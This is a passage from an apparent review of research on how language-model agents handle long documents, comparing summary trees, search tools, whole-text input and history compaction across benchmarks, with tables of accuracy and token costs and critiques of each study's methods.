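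LiteraryQA is a cleaned version of NarrativeQA, and its questions lean towards the plot as a whole. On NarrativeQA, ReadAgent had already beaten search using only its gists, without access to the original pages. The storyline tree may have helped in the same way, by giving the model the plot rather than by directing its searches. Ou and Lapata did not test the tree without the search.

How the text was divided mattered as much as the tree. Using chapters instead of scenes, while returning about the same amount of text per round, lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on DetectiveQA, 5.4 on NovelQA and 3.7 on LiteraryQA. Even the searches without the tree used scenes that a model had marked out in advance, so none of these methods searched a completely unprepared text.

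### One report full of tables

The strongest evidence for searching the original text comes from *Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026), which used a very different document, the 780-page accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat. Table rows make up 87 percent of its lines. The heading that gives a figure's unit is typically 13 lines above the figure, so a chunk that starts below the heading doesn't show whether the number is in lakh (100,000 rupees) or crore (ten million rupees).

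To give the rival methods a fair chance, Tamang and colleagues wrote a program that copies the nearest unit and year headings into each chunk. Among 2,000-character chunks that contain numbers, this cut the share without a unit from 18.0 to 0.3 percent. But 28.9 percent still had no year, because the report states the year once for a table that continues over many pages.

The paper's own system, READ, leaves the document whole. An agent gets a lexical search that ignores formatting and thousands separators, a list of the document's headings, and a command that opens up to 400 lines. It can find a number and read upwards to the headings. All the systems ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and answered the same 51 questions. BM25, in the third row, is a standard formula that ranks chunks by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

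| System | Correct answers (%) | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| READ without the list of headings | 66.7 | $0.040 |
| READ | 58.8 | $0.058 |
| BM25, one search | 51.0 | $0.020 |
| BM25 and vector search combined | 29.4 | $0.022 |
| Agent with vector search | 27.5 | $0.050 |
| Vector search, one search | 15.7 | $0.023 |

The agent with vector search had the same number of turns as READ but scored lower, so repeated searching alone does not explain READ's lead. Returning 16 chunks instead of eight raised the vector search score, but only to 35.3 percent. Chance is unlikely to explain either gap.

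READ answered four more questions correctly than BM25, a difference that chance could easily explain, and BM25 costs about a third as much. Removing the list of headings raised the score by four questions, so the list showed no benefit here, possibly because the conversion from PDF had damaged many of the headings.

These results are stronger evidence against vector search on documents of this kind than against preparation. BM25 also relies on prepared chunks, and the program that copied the headings into them needed no model. Tamang and colleagues did not test a summary tree. They wrote the questions themselves, and two of the three researchers work only for TwoSpoon, the company that paid for the study. They doubled the question set after the first 25 questions showed no significant differences. They acknowledge that the added questions cover areas where chunk-based search is weak, and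 the score for vector search dropped from 24.0 to 15.7 percent as the set grew.

### A small map, or hints in the text

An agent can also keep the original text and add a little structure to it. *PEEK* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a recursive language model a map of at most 1,024 tokens, which stays in its instructions from one question to the next. The map starts almost empty. After each of the first few questions, one model call reads the record of the agent's work and picks out what would help with other questions about the same text. A second call edits the map, and a program deletes the lowest-rated entries if the map grows too long. The map can describe what the text contains and how it is laid out, list exact values such as category names, and store results the agent has already worked out.

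With GPT-5-mini, the map raised the score on three sets of OOLONG lists from 30.3 to 58.1, from 46.5 to 69.4 and from 23.0 to 57.0. On CL-bench, where the model must learn rules from a document and apply them, the share of tasks solved rose from 14 to 26 percent. Gu and colleagues, whose group at MIT and Stanford includes an author of *Recursive Language Models*, also tried filling the map's space with the first 1,024 tokens of the text. That added only 0.7 points on average, so the gain came from what the model had learned in earlier runs. Some of the gain may come from stored results, because questions about the same list often need the same counts.

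Gu and colleagues tried three other question sets and dropped them. They grouped questions from one, BrowseComp-Plus, around shared collections of about 800 documents, but each question needed only about seven of those documents, and notes from one question were useless or misleading for the next. Another, QuALITY, had stories short enough for the model to read in a single call.

Code has a structure that a conventional program can extract exactly. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with Codex, which navigates code mostly by lexical search. On 274 bug reports, its first five suggestions included every function that needed changing in 83.2 percent of cases. LocAgent, which navigates a graph of the code, did so in 59.5 percent of cases with the same model.

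Lin and colleagues then added comments above each function, listing its callers, the functions it calls and the classes it belongs to. The agent received no new tool and no instructions about the comments. In a 20-task trial, the agent had mostly ignored an optional tool for looking up callers, so the researchers saw little point in adding a separate one.

With the comments, the agent got six more bugs right, which raised its accuracy to 85.4 percent, and its average number of tool calls fell from 35.3 to 33.7. On a harder set of 500 bugs, accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points. The comments also made the agent more consistent, roughly halving the standard deviation of its accuracy over ten runs on 50 bugs. Adding more detail, such as where each setting is used, did not improve accuracy on the first set and took 19 percent more tokens than the simple comments.

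### When an index pays for itself

An index, like GraphReader's graph, reduces total token use only once the tokens it saves across questions exceed those used to build it, so the result depends heavily on the method it is compared with.

*Indexing Long Documents for LLM-Based Analysis* reports how many tokens a model read with and without an index. Building summary indexes of ten screenplays took 2.1 million tokens, or 210,000 per screenplay. Answering 295 questions from the indexes took another 1.2 million, or about 4,070 per question. Answering them with the whole screenplay in the window each time took 12.0 million, or about 40,700 per question. Answers from the indexes were also slightly more accurate, at 55.9 percent against 52.9 percent. The first row of the table uses these measured figures, and the other rows assume a search agent that reads less.

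| Tokens the rival reads per question | Saving per question | Questions per screenplay before the index is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 40,700 (the whole screenplay) | 36,630 | 6 |
| 20,000 | 15,930 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 5,930 | 36 |
| 5,000 | 930 | 226 |
| 4,000 | none | never |

An index that easily beats rereading on cost may therefore take hundreds of questions to become cheaper than a good search agent. If a provider charged a tenth of the normal price for recently processed input, rereading the screenplay would cost about as much per question as using the index, and the index would never recover the cost of building it. Whenever the text changes enough to need a new index, the new index also has to recover its own cost.

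Many documents get only a few questions, so preparing a document can use many tokens per question. *DocFS* (2026) describes a system that turns each document into folders and files. On one set of documents with eight questions each, preparation took 116,200 tokens per document, or 14,500 per question. On a set of financial documents with an average of 4.6 questions each, it took 567,300 tokens per document, or 122,500 per question.

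Some structures can be built without a language model. Lin and colleagues' program took between 7 and 133 seconds to analyse repositories of 73,000 to 367,000 lines. *Tree Navigation Without LLM Summaries* (2026) describes a tree built for 60 documents with no model calls. RAPTOR, an earlier system that groups similar passages and summarises each group, made 682 calls for the same documents. Such a structure takes almost no computation to build, so any tokens it saves are a net saving from the first use.

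A prepared structure may not reduce reading or cost. The comments in the code raised reading by about 40,000 tokens per bug. Over 274 bugs, that is 11 million more tokens for six more correct results. Each additional correct result therefore took about 1.8 million tokens, roughly four and a half times what the agent normally reads for one bug. PEEK's map didn't save money either. Total cost rose from $5.02 to $5.10 on the first OOLONG set, from $2.24 to $2.30 on the second and from $0.93 to $2.39 on the third. Such additions make sense only if the extra accuracy or consistency is worth it to the user.

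### Which questions, and which documents

Searching the original text works better when a question depends on exact names or numbers. Lexical search beat vector search in dialogues when the harness put the results directly into the context window, and Codex beat the graph agent on code, where every function has an exact name. The advantage is greater for table cells, because no summary can keep thousands of numbers. On the 24 questions in Tamang and colleagues' set whose answer was one printed figure, READ got 70.8 percent right, BM25 62.5 percent and vector search 12.5 percent.

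The LiteraryQA and NarrativeQA results suggest that summaries written in advance work better than searching the original text for questions about the plot or theme of a whole book. Neither approach works well for counting: on NovelQA questions about how often something happens in a book, the storyline tree scored 22.4 percent and Tree of Agents scored 23.7 percent.

There is least evidence on paraphrase, where the question and the passage share few words. Tamang and colleagues accept that vector search may still have an advantage there. On NovelQA questions about meaning, such as what a symbol stands for, the storyline tree scored 54.1 percent and Tree of Agents scored 44.7 percent. Tree of Agents doesn't search, so the difference could come from the storyline tree or from the vector search used with it.

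When a document has headings, a program can outline it with little computation. Ma and colleagues' program, SHED, infers the outline from the look of the headings, since those with the same font, size and numbering usually belong to the same level. When the levels are unclear, SHED errs toward putting too much text under a heading, so that an agent that opens the right section still gets all of it. On four sets of documents, agents with this outline were 3 to 23 percent more accurate than agents with no outline or with one from another method, and their costs were up to ten times lower. In the *DocFS* tests, accuracy also fell when the agent could no longer list a document's sections and files. But a damaged outline may add nothing, as the Gujarat accounts suggest. In a novel, the chapters were a poor substitute for scenes, so a model has to create the structure, which may not be worthwhile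 for a reader with only a few questions.

### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would use the same strong base model, harness and search tools, and vary only the structure the agent receives. The agent would get no structure in one version, an outline taken from the document's headings in another, and a tree of model-written summaries in a third. A fourth version would provide the tree and the original pages but no search, to show whether the tree helps the agent find passages or simply contains the answer. The test would include documents with and without headings. People who had not seen the systems would write the questions and sort them by type beforehand, and the token counts would include the tokens used to build each structure.

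The test would also have to be large. Tamang and colleagues estimate that 51 questions can reliably detect only gaps of about 28 points or more. Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed, so detecting a five-point gap would take about 1,600 questions by the same estimate, or fewer if the analysis compares the systems question by question. Each version would also need several runs. Without the added comments, the accuracy of Lin and colleagues' agent on 50 bugs had a standard deviation of about four points between runs, which is larger than the improvement from adding the comments.

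## Is it better to put the whole text in the window?

A model that reads the whole text in one call needs no summaries, index or search tool, so it can't miss a passage because a search used the wrong word or looked for the wrong thing. Windows of a million tokens hold most books. On the LoCoMo benchmark, whose conversations fit easily in the window, giving the model the full history did better than every memory system that Goel and colleagues tested. Full input also did better in one comparison on whole books.

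Strong models can find facts in a long input. RULER has 13 synthetic tasks, most of which involve finding facts hidden in a long text. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, GPT-5.4 received the whole document and scored 92.9 to 95.4 out of 100 on RULER at every length from 10,000 to 320,000 tokens.

But some texts don't fit in any window. The same paper estimates that the US tax code has roughly 3 million tokens and the source code of the Linux kernel about 300 million. Texts that do fit can be expensive to read, and context rot lowers accuracy on some questions about them.

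### The price of a long input

Tirmazi and colleagues consider a history of 800,000 tokens. At Claude Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens, reading the whole history once costs $8, and reading 20,000 tokens of it costs 20 cents. If the provider charges a tenth of that price for text it has recently processed, each later question about the same history costs 80 cents.

Long inputs also make each output token more expensive to produce. A model stores data for every token in its window and reads that data to write each new token, so long inputs slow it down and take up memory that could serve other users. Belcak and colleagues measured this on rented graphics processors with three open-weight models. Writing a token with a 256,000-token window cost 3.6 times as much as with a 16,000-token window for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next. Customers rarely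 notice, because providers usually charge the same price per token at any length.

### Seven benchmarks with the text in files

Belcak and colleagues argue that long windows are unnecessary. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on seven benchmarks with long inputs. In the baseline, the model was supposed to receive the whole input. In the other version, the text stayed in files and the model read parts of it with shell commands such as grep, or with a command that shows up to 8,000 characters at a time. The harness limited the window to between 16,000 and 48,000 tokens and compacted the context when the window was nearly full.

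For one question, the agent had to work out which of three research papers cited which. It searched two of the papers for the name "OpenMoE", found it in one paper's reference list, and read the first 1,000 characters of that paper to confirm its title.

Three of the benchmarks use realistic documents. LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions about documents, dialogues and code. LOONG has 1,600 questions about sets of financial reports, legal cases or academic papers, and AA-LCR has 100 questions about sets of documents averaging 100,000 tokens. The other four test whether a model can recover facts or numbers scattered through a long text. The table gives the baseline scores and how they changed when the agent read from files. The ranges cover different window limits.

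| Benchmark | Agent's window limit (tokens) | Opus 4.5, full input | Change | GPT-5.6 Sol, full input | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 16,000 | 68.0 | −0.4 | 70.8 | +1.8 |
| LOONG | 16,000 to 48,000 | 70.1 | +9.2 to +10.1 | 79.3 | +3.4 to +5.3 |
| AA-LCR | 16,000 to 32,000 | 65.0 | +15.0 to +19.0 | 82.0 | +1.0 |
| Needle in a Haystack | 48,000 | 60.0 | +40.0 | 80.0 | +20.0 |
| RULER | 16,000 | 62.5 | +33.2 | 65.5 | +30.9 |
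| Counting-Stars | 16,000 | 65.1 | +16.1 | 76.6 | +4.6 |
| BABILong | 16,000 | 67.1 | +24.9 | 70.7 | +23.3 |

The Counting-Stars figures are the share of questions on which the model recovered every number correctly. The average scores on the benchmark hardly changed, rising from 98.5 to 99.7 for Opus and from 99.3 to 99.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How much of the saving is an estimate

Belcak and colleagues report that the agent was 6.5 to 54.6 times cheaper than full input with Opus, and 4.4 to 233 times cheaper with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures include a discount that no provider offers. In their hardware measurements, serving a model with a 16,000-token window cost on average a fifth as much per written token as serving it with a 256,000-token window. They assumed that a provider could pass this on, and estimated the price for a window limit $W$ of at least 16,000 tokens as

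$$p(W) = P\left(0.2 + 0.8 \cdot \frac{W - 16{,}000}{W_{\max} - 16{,}000}\right)$$

where $P$ is the list price and $W_{\max}$ is 200,000 tokens for Opus and 272,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At a limit of 16,000 tokens, this multiplies the saving by five. The table shows how many times cheaper the agent was than full input, with and without the discount.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, list price | Opus 4.5, estimated | GPT-5.6 Sol, list price | GPT-5.6 Sol, estimated |
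|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| LOONG | 2.6 to 2.7 | 7.6 to 13.6 | 2.6 to 4.4 | 12.9 to 17.4 |
| AA-LCR | 1.8 to 2.0 | 6.5 to 9.8 | 3.2 to 3.5 | 13.9 to 16.2 |
| Needle in a Haystack | 18.5 | 54.6 | 70 | 233 |
| RULER | 8.6 | 42.8 | 16.1 | 80.4 |
| Counting-Stars | 5.2 | 25.9 | 8.1 | 40.7 |
| BABILong | 6.3 | 31.5 | 17.6 | 88.1 |

At list prices, the agent was still cheaper in every case except GPT-5.6 Sol on LongBench v2, where it cost 14 percent more. On the three sets of realistic documents, it was at most 4.4 times cheaper.

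The discount has a weak basis. Belcak and colleagues measured only how fast a model generates output after processing its input, but they also applied the discount to input tokens, which account for almost all of the baseline's cost. On LOONG, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol processed 272 million input tokens and generated 0.1 million output tokens.

### What the baseline models received

Belcak and colleagues don't explain what happened to inputs that were too long for the baseline, although this matters on several of the benchmarks.

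The RULER texts were 256,000 or 500,000 tokens long, so none of them fit in Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window. Both lengths fit in GPT-5.6 Sol's window, but the model scored only 65.5, while the older GPT-5.4 scored 95.4 on RULER texts of 320,000 tokens.

BABILong's 550 questions come with texts of five lengths, from 64,000 to a million tokens. If each length has 110 questions, the longest texts alone total about 110 million tokens. The baseline's recorded input for the whole benchmark was only 72.1 million tokens with Opus and 69.4 million with GPT-5.6 Sol, so a large part of the text can't have reached either model.

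The Needle in a Haystack scores are also suspicious, because they equal exactly 75 correct answers out of 125 for Opus and 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the test has 25 questions at each of five lengths, Opus may have got every question right at three lengths and none at the other two, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have failed at only one length. Rejected inputs would produce such round numbers, but context rot rarely would.

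On LongBench v2, Belcak and colleagues' baseline seems to have been an agent as well. *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used a sample of 200 LongBench v2 questions whose texts average 188,000 tokens. Pasting in texts of that length for all 503 questions would take about 95 million tokens. With Opus, the baseline read only 17.6 million new tokens and reread 263.4 million tokens of stored text. A single call doesn't reread anything, so the baseline probably read files step by step without compaction. If so, the near-tie on this benchmark isn't evidence about whether full input is better.

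AA-LCR and Counting-Stars are the cleanest comparisons, because their texts fit in both models' windows. On AA-LCR, the agent answered 15 to 19 more questions out of 100 correctly with Opus, a large improvement, and one more with GPT-5.6 Sol. LOONG's texts average 170,000 tokens, so they should fit in GPT-5.6 Sol's window, and the agent's gain of 3.4 to 5.3 points with that model across 1,600 questions is probably real.

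### Questions that depend on most of the text

Most questions in the seven benchmarks need only a few passages. In four of the benchmarks, a limited number of facts or numbers are hidden in the text, so a good search can find them. AA-LCR and LOONG questions draw on several documents, but usually only on particular figures or clauses in them.

None of the seven benchmarks is information-dense as a whole. Two of RULER's 13 tasks require finding the most common words, but a short program can count words exactly without the model reading them. A task like OOLONG is harder because code alone can't do the counting. Belcak and colleagues conclude that long contexts are unnecessary, but acknowledge that their evidence doesn't rule out tasks for which long contexts would help.

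The available tests do not support the idea that a large window is better for information-dense tasks, even though the model has to read everything in them. When GPT-5.4 received the whole text, its OOLONG score fell from 71.8 at 10,000 tokens to 47.9 at 320,000, although its RULER score hardly changed over the same range.

Cao and colleagues compared giving GPT-5 the full text as input with having Codex, also running GPT-5, read the text from files. They tested both on 200 questions from each benchmark. OOLONG-Real uses transcripts of role-playing game sessions.

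| Benchmark | Average length (tokens) | Full input | Codex | Recursive language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 188,000 | 61.0 | 61.5 | 54.0 |
| OOLONG, synthetic | 536,000 | 59.2 | 71.8 | 64.4 |
| OOLONG-Real | 385,000 | 22.5 | 33.7 | 23.1 |

On LongBench v2, full input and Codex differed by one question, and both did better than the recursive language model. Codex was clearly ahead on the information-dense sets. For the full-input condition, Cao and colleagues split any text over 200,000 tokens into overlapping windows of that size, had GPT-5 answer from each, and had it combine the answers. For many of the OOLONG questions, the comparison is therefore between two ways of dividing a text rather than between an agent and a single reading.

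### Where agents overtake the plain model

The right choice also depends on length. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5 with a recursive language model built on it, using texts of about 8,000 to 262,000 tokens. GPT-5 alone was slightly better on the shortest texts, but the recursive language model was consistently better beyond about 16,000 tokens.

On a short text, an agent has more ways to fail than a plain model, because it has to write working code, divide the text sensibly and combine the partial answers. Context rot has little effect on the plain model at that length. As the text gets longer, the plain model's accuracy falls faster than the agent's, and at some length the two are equally accurate.

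The text length at which an agent with external memory matches a model given the whole text depends on the task. On OOLONG, GPT-5.4 with the whole text scored 66.6 at 20,000 tokens, 60.0 at 40,000 and 53.9 at 80,000, so a hypothetical agent that scored 60 at every length would match it at 40,000 tokens. On RULER, GPT-5.4 stayed near 95, so the same agent would score lower at every length tested.

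This may be why Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, found a later crossover. They tested on OOLONG and all of LongBench v2, and recursive language models often did worse than the plain model on texts shorter than 131,000 tokens. They averaged their results on either side of that length, so the crossover may be earlier for some tasks. Recursive calls helped more with code and structured data than with dialogues and documents, where the model has to understand material spread through the text. The base model matters too, and Kimi K2 did worse under a code harness than with the text in its window.

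In principle, an agent could do at least as well as the plain model on a short text by printing it in full and answering directly, but Zhang and colleagues point out that models don't do this reliably. The harness can instead check the text's length before the model starts, then put short texts in the window and keep longer ones in files.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would give both methods the same model, reasoning settings and budget, and use texts that fit in the model's window with room left for the answer. *Skip the Compressor* (2026), a study of coding agents, likewise recommends comparing methods by their final results at equal budgets.

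Time alone is a poor measure of budget. Alizadeh and colleagues' system runs eight attempts at a question and picks one, based on how often the attempts agree, how confident the model says it is and how long its reasoning was. With GPT-5 it scored 65.5 on OOLONG, compared with 53.0 for a recursive language model. They describe the two as having the same time budget because the eight attempts run in parallel, but eight attempts use roughly eight times as many tokens as one. Measured by list price, GPT-5.6 Sol's agent on AA-LCR could have tried each question three times for the price of one full reading.

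Which approach is cheaper also depends on the number of questions per text. Reading an average LOONG text with GPT-5.6 Sol costs about 68 cents, and rereading it while the provider still has it stored costs a tenth as much, about 7 cents. The agent with a 48,000-token limit costs about 16 cents per question. Putting the whole text in the window therefore becomes cheaper overall from the seventh question, provided the text stays stored between questions.

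*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) comes close to this design for coding. Two harnesses ran Qwen3.6 on the same 169 tasks at three window sizes, with 480 seconds per task. Their scores differed most with a 20,480-token window and were almost the same with a 262,144-token window, when fewer than 1 percent of tasks reached the window limit. The researchers tested the three window sizes one after another, so changes between runs may have contributed to this pattern.

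Running such a test on documents would show whether an agent does better even when the baseline sees the whole text, and at what length to switch to the agent for each kind of question. It would be of little use for texts of several million tokens, which a model can't read in one pass.

### Compacting an agent's own history

An agent's own history also takes up space in the window, and the harness usually sends all of it with every call. If an agent makes 100 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 4.95 million tokens of history in total. If the harness replaces the history with a 2,000-token note after every 20 calls, the total falls to 1.11 million.

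Belcak and colleagues tested this on six benchmarks with several window limits. When the window was about three quarters full, the harness asked the model for a note, then started a new conversation with the task and the note. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on three of the benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (500 software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks) and FRAMES (824 multi-hop questions).

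| Benchmark and model | Full history | 48,000-token limit | 32,000 | 24,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 | 70.0 | 73.6 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 68.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 88.8 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 84.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Opus 4.5 | 47.2 | 50.6 | 52.8 | 50.6 | 48.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6 | 88.8 | 86.5 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| FRAMES, Opus 4.5 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 79.4 | 77.3 | 79.6 |
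| FRAMES, GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.2 | 88.7 | 88.0 | 86.9 | 87.1 |

Over all six benchmarks, the change ranged from −3.7 to +5.6 points for Opus and from −3.3 to +4.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. FRAMES is the only one of the three on which every setting lowered accuracy, perhaps because agents must collect evidence from as many as 15 articles. Even a harness that compacted after every action lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by only 2.0 points on SWE-bench Verified and 3.3 on Terminal-Bench, and it slightly raised Opus's scores.

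However, these histories were mostly short. With no compaction, the median history on SWE-bench Verified was 32,000 tokens for Opus and 18,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the 48,000-token limit, more than half of the tasks finished without compaction. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* also found that successful runs usually stayed below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens and that longer runs succeeded less often, though harder bugs probably take longer to fix.

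On SWE-bench Verified, compaction lowered Opus's cost at list prices from $420 to between $296 and $380, but raised GPT-5.6 Sol's from $168 to between $184 and $203. GPT-5.6 Sol's reported saving therefore comes entirely from the assumed discount.

Rewriting the history can increase costs, because the provider can reuse its stored work only up to the first change. Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, found that reprocessing text costs about five to six times as much as reusing it with the models they studied. Continually dropping the oldest messages made agents 7 to 9 percent more expensive than keeping the full history. Their method therefore leaves the history alone until it reaches a limit. A program then drops every result longer than 500 characters, except those in the most recent turns, and keeps the agent's commands and the shorter results. The agent can run a command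 again if it needs a dropped result. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this is safer than a summary, because a model with a mostly accurate summary may treat it as complete and not go back to the files.

In a test with Kimi K2.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at a 16,000-token limit, agents with this method solved 61.4 percent of tasks, compared with 55.5 percent for agents with summaries and 59.2 percent for agents with their full history. At 8,000 tokens, agents with this method solved 50.0 percent and agents with summaries solved 43.0 percent.

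The most demanding test was KernelBench, where agents repeatedly improve programs that run on graphics processors. Without compaction, 98 percent of Kimi K2.7's runs filled its 256,000-token window before completing the planned 200 steps, and the final programs were on average 1.30 times as fast as the standard version. With compaction, the programs reached 2.23 times the standard version's speed after 200 steps and 3.58 times after 400.

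Belcak and colleagues also describe a task on which compaction must eventually fail. An agent uses a tool that tosses a coin and reports the result, and a user may later ask for the outcome of any toss. Each outcome is like one of the unrelated yes-or-no facts described earlier, so a note of 14,000 bits can record at most 14,000 tosses exactly.

A larger window only postpones the failure. Writing a new summary of the complete history for each question would avoid the failure but be far too slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculated that writing a 100,000-token summary of the 800,000-token history above would take 26 minutes and cost $13.

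Belcak and colleagues solve this by saving every message in a file that the agent can search. A one-line program can then look up any toss. But if the user asks how many of an agent's 5,000 customer conversations ended with the customer annoyed, the saved file is itself a long text, and someone has to judge every entry in it. None of their seven benchmarks contains a question of that kind.

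## Do stronger models gain more or less?

A strong model might gain more from external memory than a weak one, because it chooses better passages, writes better searches and notices its mistakes. It might also gain less, because it already answers well with the whole text in its window or can navigate the raw files on its own. Testing this requires measuring the gain, which is the agent's score minus the same model's score with a simpler method, but many studies report only the agent's score.

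### How the gain can rise and then fall

A moderate difference in ability at each step becomes a large difference in the result. In the earlier summary tree, a model needs to make three correct choices. A model with 90 percent accuracy on each choice succeeds 73 percent of the time, while one with 70 percent accuracy succeeds only 34 percent of the time. With ten choices, the success rates fall to 35 and 3 percent.

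Going back to search again after a failure helps both models but doesn't close the gap between them. If each model noticed half of its failed searches and retried those once, with the same chance of success as the first time, the better model would succeed 83 percent of the time and the weaker one 46 percent.

The accuracy of a model that reads the whole text also rises with ability, and it can't go above 100 percent. The table combines the two. The agent column assumes three choices and a correct answer whenever the agent finds the right chunk. The whole-text figures are invented for illustration.

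| Chance that each choice is right (%) | Agent's accuracy | Accuracy with the whole text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 | 15 | −2 |
| 70 | 34 | 25 | +9 |
| 90 | 73 | 45 | +28 |
| 98 | 94 | 92 | +2 |

With these numbers, both hypotheses hold. Stronger models gain more until they can answer most questions without help, and then they gain less. The point where the gain peaks also depends on the task. If the text gets longer and context rot lowers the scores in the third column, there is again a lot to gain for a model that was already answering most questions without help.

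### MemWalker on three models

MemWalker's developers tested their summary tree in 2023 with three open models, each with and without an instruction to write down its reasons before each choice. The table gives, in percent, each model's accuracy on QuALITY and the share of its replies that named a valid action in the required format.

| Model | Accuracy, with reasons | Valid replies | Accuracy, without reasons | Valid replies |
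|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 39.6 | 73.2 | 48.1 | 97.4 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 52.0 | 86.1 | 59.9 | 100.0 |
| Stable Beluga 2, 70 billion | 67.4 | 92.5 | 66.8 | 100.0 |

Writing reasons lowered the accuracy of both Llama models on all three datasets and raised Stable Beluga 2's on all three. Stable Beluga 2 answered only one more question correctly out of 187 on QuALITY, but seven more out of 101 on GovReport.

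The smallest model struggled partly with the reply format, since the share of its replies that were valid rose from 73.2 to 97.4 percent when it no longer had to write reasons. But even then it scored 18.7 points below Stable Beluga 2, so it was also worse at choosing passages or at reading them. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Stable Beluga 2, a further-trained version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, scored 15.4 points higher than the original.

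Chen and colleagues did not run the Llama models without the tree, so their results don't show how much the tree helped or hurt. The nearest comparison is with two other 13-billion-parameter models that had larger windows and read the text directly. On SummScreenFD, the set of television and film scripts, those models scored 65.0 and 62.4 percent, while the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 20.9 percent with the tree, or 25.8 percent when it did not write out its reasons. On QuALITY, the two models scored about the same as Llama did with the tree. The models differ in more than their method, but the gap of about 40 points on SummScreenFD suggests that a tree can greatly lower a weak model's scores.

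Chen and colleagues concluded that a model has to pass a threshold of reasoning ability, below which its errors compound. They said this requires at least 70 billion parameters and training to follow instructions. They predicted that methods like MemWalker would become "more and more effective" as models improved.

### Recursive language models, and three ways to measure a gain

Zhang and colleagues ran the same four benchmarks with GPT-5, the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, which had no training for this way of working. The table gives each model's score alone and then as a recursive language model. The scores are from the January 2026 version of the paper, before GPT-5's OOLONG score was revised.

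| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 24.0 → 62.0 | 20.0 → 56.0 | 4.0 → 26.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 → 91.3 | 0.0 → 44.7 | 0.0 → 2.0 |
| OOLONG | 44.0 → 56.5 | 36.0 → 48.0 | 0.0 → 24.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 → 58.0 | 0.1 → 23.1 | 0.1 → 4.3 |

BrowseComp-Plus shows the effect of model ability most clearly. Its texts don't fit in any of the models' context windows, so every model has a baseline score of zero. With external memory, GPT-5 answered 137 of the 150 questions correctly, Qwen3-Coder answered 67, and Qwen3-8B answered 3.

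On CodeQA, the stronger models gained more in points but less in percent. GPT-5 gained 38 points (158 percent), Qwen3-Coder 36 (180 percent) and Qwen3-8B 22 (550 percent). But Qwen3-8B's 550 percent gain is a rise from two right answers out of 50 to 13, which is about what guessing would give. Its starting score was low partly because of texts too long for its context window.

A third measure is the share of the model's failures that the method removes. On CodeQA, that is 50 percent for GPT-5, 45 percent for Qwen3-Coder and 23 percent for Qwen3-8B. It is fairer to strong models, which have fewer points left to gain. Relative gains are misleading when the starting score is near zero. On OOLONG-Pairs they would be thousands of percent for all three models, and those figures would be partly an effect of rounding, because the paper rounds every nonzero score below 0.1 up to 0.1.

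OOLONG is the exception to the pattern. Qwen3-8B gained 24 points, about twice as many as the larger models, but its baseline score of zero includes runs in which the text exceeded its window. GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder, which could read the whole text, gained almost the same amount.

Alizadeh and colleagues reran the comparison and found a similar gap on BrowseComp-Plus, with scores of 86.0 for GPT-5 and 37.1 for Qwen3-Coder. The two studies differ on which model benefits from sub-calls. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, sub-calls helped GPT-5 on all four benchmarks, while Qwen3-Coder did better without them on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus. In the rerun, sub-calls helped Qwen3-Coder on all three benchmarks, while GPT-5 did better without them on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus. Most of these differences amount to a few questions, so neither result is a good basis for deciding which models should make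 sub-calls.

### A reproduction with two other models

In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (March 2026), Daren Wang tested recursive language models with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, using one and two levels of sub-calls.

| Test and model | Text in the window | Depth one | Depth two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG, Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| Single needle, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
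| Single needle, Kimi K2 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Taken at face value, the OOLONG rows support the hypothesis that strong models need less help. The model that failed alone gained 42 points, and the one that did well alone lost 27. Both models scored lower at depth two than at depth one.

However, DeepSeek scored zero because of how it formatted its answers, according to Wang's appendix. The model had found the answers but wrote long explanations instead of the short form the scoring program required, such as "Answer: number". The recursive version gained at least some of its 42 points by answering in a form the program could read, so we can't tell from these results whether DeepSeek improved at the task itself, or by how much.

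Formatting also contributed to Kimi K2's loss. At first the harness could not read any of its recursive runs, because the model wrapped its reasoning in markers the harness did not expect. Wang fixed this, but Kimi still often replied with a line of Python that would print the answer, rather than the answer itself.

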